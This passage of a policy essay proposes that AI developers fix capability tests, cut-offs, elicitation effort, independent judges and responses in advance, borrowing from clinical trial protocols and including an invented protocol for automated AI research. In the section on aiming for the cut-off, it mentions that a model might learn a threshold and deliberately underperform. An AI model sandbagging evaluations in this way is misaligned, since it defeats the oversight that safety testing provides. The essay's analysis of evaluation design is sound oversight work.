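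The defence based on poor wording and the case for honouring thresholds conflict less than they seem to. In February 2026, Anthropic could have added its new threshold for the pace of progress and kept the old one for replacing a researcher until a model had either reached it or clearly fallen short. If a model had reached the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make the affirmative case it had promised, which would have taken a lot of work but wouldn't necessarily have meant a pause. The company had already written a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The perverse-incentive argument is strongest for promises that are too burdensome to keep, and Anthropic could probably have kept this one.

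## How to fix the test and the response in advance

Many of the arguments in 2026 about Anthropic's thresholds were about questions the company could have settled earlier, such as how to count survey answers or what to do once a model saturates the tests. Clinical researchers settle such questions in a trial protocol before they enrol the first patient. An AI developer could make a similar precommitment by publishing the test, the cut-off and the response before it tests a model.

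### What medicine asks of a trial that uses a surrogate

In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) set out a checklist for researchers planning a trial whose main outcome is a surrogate. It adds nine items to SPIRIT, the standard list of what a trial protocol should contain. To choose the items, they surveyed nearly 200 people from 30 countries, including statisticians, regulators and patients.

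Researchers should state that the main outcome is a surrogate, name the outcome it stands in for and explain why they are using it. They should list the other surrogates they considered, which makes it harder to cherry-pick one, and give evidence that their choice is valid for this disease and this kind of treatment. They should say whether the trial is large enough to detect an effect on the surrogate that would predict a real benefit, which is a practical use of the surrogate threshold effect. They should also say how they will later check the true endpoint, and whether a trial this small and short could reveal harms.

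The remaining items cover sharing the data and telling participants that the trial measures a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues found no published protocol that told participants this, so they wrote their own example.

A companion checklist, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), lists much the same information to report once the trial is over, so readers can compare the report with the plan. It cites an analysis of 109 trials from 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as the main outcome. Only 37 of the reports discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

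Neither checklist requires a good surrogate, so a researcher can comply by writing that no evidence supports the one used in the trial. But an ethics committee or funder that reads this in a protocol can object before the trial begins.

### Two proposals for AI tests

The closest AI equivalent is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Under this standard, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and how they marked the answers. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what they meant.

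STREAM is mainly for reports that developers write after testing, but many of its items would work better as promises made before testing. It already covers which results would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong and whether the developer registered those results in advance.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should publish the assumptions behind their tests, such as the assumption that a test adequately elicits a model's capabilities, and have outside experts review them. They also argue that regulators should halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions.

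They also think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a strict version of the rule would stop much of today's frontier development. A milder version would treat a low score as inconclusive, rather than as a fail, whenever the reviewers rejected an assumption. Developers would still have a reason to defend their assumptions, but a gap in their argument would not automatically halt development.

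### Nine things to settle before testing

| What to settle | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| Test version, with tasks that an outsider keeps secret | Switching to an easier test, or training on the questions |
| Elicitation effort | A low score that only reflects a lack of effort |
| Number of runs | Repeating the test until the model fails |
| Scoring | Changing the marking after seeing the answers |
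| Cut-off, margin and treatment of uncertainty | Moving the line just above the model's score |
| How to combine conflicting tests | Relying on whichever result is most reassuring |
| Response and deadline | Months of discussion while staff keep using the model |
| Who judges | A verdict from people who want to release the model |
| How to amend the rules | Rewriting them for a model that has just passed |

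Elicitation rules should specify which version of the model to test as well as how much effort to put into eliciting its capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues warn that active safeguards can hide what a model can do. Scoring rules matter even when a change improves the test. OpenAI made one biology benchmark harder by replacing its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless the company documents the change.

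The rule for handling conflicting test results can matter more than the quality of any one test. Suppose a developer has three independent tests, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. If the developer responds only when a model passes all three, it catches 51% of dangerous models and almost never restricts a harmless one. If it responds when a model passes any one of them, it catches 99% but restricts 27% of harmless models. Either rule may be defensible, depending on how burdensome the response is. A developer that promises only to weigh the evidence as a whole can still choose between these rules after seeing the scores.

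### An invented protocol for automated AI research

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model could do the job of a newly hired AI researcher. Before the model finishes training, the company publishes this protocol.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Danger | AI speeds up AI research faster than the company can check new models |
| Capability threshold | The model can complete half of the week-long projects that new researchers receive, without help |
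| Test | 100 such projects, which staff finished too recently for them to be in the model's training data. An outside evaluator chooses and keeps them |
| Elicitation | The strongest internal version, without refusals. Staff have ten working days to improve its tools on practice projects, and it may use $5,000 of computing per project |
| Elicitation check | The evaluator doubles the budget on 20 projects. If the model completes more than one extra project, a low score cannot count as a fail |
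| Runs | One scored run. The company also publishes any run that a technical fault spoils |
| Scoring | Two outside researchers mark each project without knowing whether a person or the model did it. A third settles disagreements |
| Cut-off | 30 projects. To rule the threshold out, the whole 95% range must be below 30 |
| Other evidence | Surveys and other tests can make the verdict more serious, but not less |
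| Judge | Five outsiders with no financial stake in the company, who rule within 21 days |
| Expiry | A fail is valid for 90 days |
| Later check | After six months, the company compares the result with the actual pace of its research |
| Amendments | Changes that loosen the rules apply only to models that nobody has tested yet |

The gap of 20 projects between the cut-off and the capability threshold is the safety margin. If each marker spends two hours on a project, marking takes about 400 hours, or a week's work for ten people. The computing for the main run costs at most $500,000.

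With 100 projects, a score of 25 has a 95% range of roughly 17 to 33, so a true level of 30 is still possible. Only a score of 21 or lower would rule it out.

| Projects completed | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 or fewer, and the elicitation check is met | Fail | Staff use the model normally and test it again within 90 days |
| 22 to 29, or a lower score without the check | Unclear | A person approves every experiment the model proposes. The company has 45 days to run a second test or treat the result as a pass |
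| 30 to 89 | Pass | Within 24 hours, staff stop using the model to develop its successor. They may resume when the judges accept the company's safety plan |
| 90 or more | Pass on a saturated test | The same as a pass, and the company must also commission a harder test |

Suppose the model completes 18 projects, which is too few to pass. When the evaluator doubles the budget on 20 of the test's projects, the model completes seven of them instead of four. The verdict is then unclear, because the original budget limited how many projects the model could complete.

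If the model instead completes 26, the company can run 100 new projects and combine the results. A score of 20 on the second set would give 46 out of 200, or 23%, with a range of about 17% to 29%, which rules the threshold out. Combining the scores stops the company from keeping only the better one. (Two chances to rule the threshold out slightly increase the risk of a mistaken all-clear, so a real protocol would need a stricter range.)

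Without a limit on runs, the company could repeat the test until the model scored low enough. A model whose true level is exactly 30 has about a 3% chance of scoring 21 or lower. If the company ran the test ten times and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such score would be about a quarter.

The rule also gives the company a reason to run a large test. With only 25 projects, the company could rule the threshold out only if the model completed three or fewer.

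If the model completes 96 projects, the company may say that the projects were too easy to represent a researcher's job. It could be right, but it has to show this with a harder test that the judges approve before any model attempts it, and the restriction stays until it does. Under this protocol, Anthropic could not have used a staff survey to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold, as it did after the model saturated its automated tests.

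The protocol has weaknesses too. Its tasks don't measure the ability to work out which projects are worth doing, which a new researcher also needs. No one knows how completing 30 projects relates to the pace of AI progress. The check after six months is meant to test that relationship, much as a confirmatory trial tests a surrogate, but it would come too late to affect the decision about this model.

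### Separating the markers from the judges

Large clinical trials often divide judging between two groups. An adjudication committee decides whether each event meets the trial's definition, such as whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received. A data monitoring committee sees the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it, as happened in ACCORD. Researchers following the basic SPIRIT list are expected to describe both groups, say whether the monitoring committee is independent of the sponsor, and name who makes the final decision to stop.

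In the invented protocol, the outside markers act as the adjudication committee and the five judges as the monitoring committee. Developers currently do most of this work themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans* notes that at Google DeepMind, for example, internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

Anthropic announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

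Anthropic can still remove confidential evidence, as it did from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers show hazardous test details to an independent body, which would then publish a statement about them.

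Medical monitoring committees also keep interim data secret, so secrecy alone doesn't disqualify a judge. But researchers normally publish a trial's results when it ends. AI companies could similarly set a date for lifting their redactions, since a training method that would help competitors today may be common knowledge in a year.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and that some of its people are too close to the company to meet the standards for accounting auditors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

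METR was willing to criticise Anthropic's August report, which is some evidence that it is independent, but an evaluator that a company can dismiss may still hold back criticism. A company could reduce this problem by committing in advance to give the judges a fixed contract that it can't end early, and to carry out the response their verdict requires without another decision by management.

The people who judge the test results also have to be paid. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That should help with the shortage of staff, but Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI. Drug companies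 usually pay the members of their monitoring committees, so payment by the developer is acceptable if it doesn't depend on what the evaluators conclude.

### What companies have fixed so far

A few companies have published numerical cut-offs. In its August 2025 framework, xAI, the maker of Grok, said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. It also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. These rules are easy to check, but they concern safeguards and behaviour, not dangerous ability. A model that could design a weapon would satisfy the first rule if it refused to answer the restricted questions.

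In 2024, Magic, a small company that builds coding models, promised to run a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This was a sensible use of a remote proxy, because a false alarm would only lead to more testing. But leading models had passed 50% by 2025, so the cut-off no longer separates the models that need close attention from the rest.

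Most frameworks are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. These scores measure companies' written frameworks, not how carefully they behave. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot without new science.

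Companies have also begun to commit to responses that don't depend on a score. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before staff can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Nobody can avoid the wait by disputing a test result. But two weeks is short, since elicitation alone would take that long under the invented protocol, and METR's investigation ran from August to October. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would leave time for a real test and an outside verdict.

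OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is still working on the framework. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless the company produced the documents, so delay would no longer favour the people who want to continue.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

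| Rules | What a developer must do |
|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Review the framework at least once a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, after lawmakers revised the act in 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Record how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Reassess the framework at least once a year |

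Under these rules, a company could still rewrite its framework after seeing a test result, as long as it disclosed the change. A company in California could test a model on Monday, raise its threshold on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the release, but it could wait another four weeks before justifying the new threshold.

California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a precise response is easier to fine than one that promises to act "as appropriate", so the law may discourage the precision that a precommitment needs.

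OpenAI now has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second of which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules. If OpenAI changed only the first, it isn't clear that it would have to justify the change publicly.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own precautions while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. One reason for this approach is that lawmakers might choose bad tests. But lawmakers could let companies choose the tests and still require that, if a company loosens its rules, the change applies only to models it has not yet tested. Companies could tighten their rules at any time.

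Federal law may soon add to these rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside companies. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants the law to be mainly a minimum standard, so states could set stricter rules about amendments.

### When the test goes out of date

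AI models improve so quickly that a test may be obsolete within months of publication. A company that had promised in 2024 to rely on one biology benchmark might now be restricting every model or none.

A protocol can deal with this by specifying in advance how the company replaces a test. The 90-day expiry date in the example is a start. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows by about three-quarters in 90 days, so an old fail is soon weak evidence of what the newest model can do. When a result expires, the verdict should become unclear, which gives the company a reason to prepare the next test early. STREAM also asks developers to predict how models will perform in the near future. If a model scores far above the prediction, that is a sign that the dates are too far apart.

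When the company changes tests, it should give the next model both versions and report both results. Suppose that model completes 34 of the old projects, which is a pass, but only 15 of the new ones, and the company says the old projects had leaked into the training data. The judges can check this by comparing the model's success on projects that leaked with its success on those that didn't. The old result should stand until the judges accept the company's explanation.

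### When a company aims for the cut-off

If everyone knows that completing 30 projects triggers a restriction, a company may try to build a model that completes only 29. Its staff could spend less effort on elicitation or leave certain skills out of training. A model might also learn the cut-off from its training data and deliberately underperform.

McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests to make its diesel cars look cleaner than they were. The published limit gave Volkswagen a target, but it also let regulators prove that the cars broke the rules. Public cut-offs would similarly let outsiders see whether an AI company's models kept scoring just below the line. In the invented protocol, a score of 29 would also be unclear, so the AI company would gain much less from it than if a single point separated a restriction from normal use.

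A company can keep some details secret and still prove later that it didn't change them. It writes them in a document and runs the document through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short code. Changing one word produces a different code, and working out the text from the code is impractical. The company publishes the code before the test and the document afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. If the document contained only the cut-off, an outsider could find it by hashing every number from 0 to 100 until the code matched, so the company should add a long string of random characters to the document.

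Sealed commitments have two drawbacks. The company's own staff still know what is inside, so the seal doesn't stop them from aiming for the cut-off. To prevent that, an outside evaluator would have to choose the tasks and keep them secret. A company could also seal five protocols with different cut-offs and open only the one that suits it, like researchers who register several versions of their outcomes. It should therefore number every sealed document and promise to open all of them by a set date.

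It is better to keep as little secret as possible, because outsiders can't criticise a bad rule they haven't seen. The tasks need to be secret and the exact cut-off may need to be, but the response and the names of the judges don't.

### When the response looks like a mistake

A fixed rule will sometimes lead to the wrong response. The model might pass the test because of a fault in the marking software, or the restriction might stop staff from repairing a serious security flaw. Following the rule anyway could do harm and make people less willing to adopt such rules in future.

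Medicine leaves some room for judgment about when to stop a trial. Researchers who follow SPIRIT describe their "stopping guidelines", and monitoring committees can depart from them when the evidence as a whole supports a different decision. But the committee that makes this decision does not profit from sales of the drug.

An AI protocol could include an override on similar terms. Only the judges could approve it, and the company would publish the original verdict and the reason for the exception within a few days. The override would apply to one model and lapse after 30 days unless the judges renewed it. Making the response stricter would need no approval.

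A mild first response also makes mistakes easier to tolerate. In the invented protocol, an unclear result only requires people to approve the model's experiments for up to 45 days while the company runs a second test.

When people say everyone thinks a response is a mistake, they may mean everyone at the company. If the mistake is that obvious, they should easily be able to convince five outsiders who have nothing to gain.
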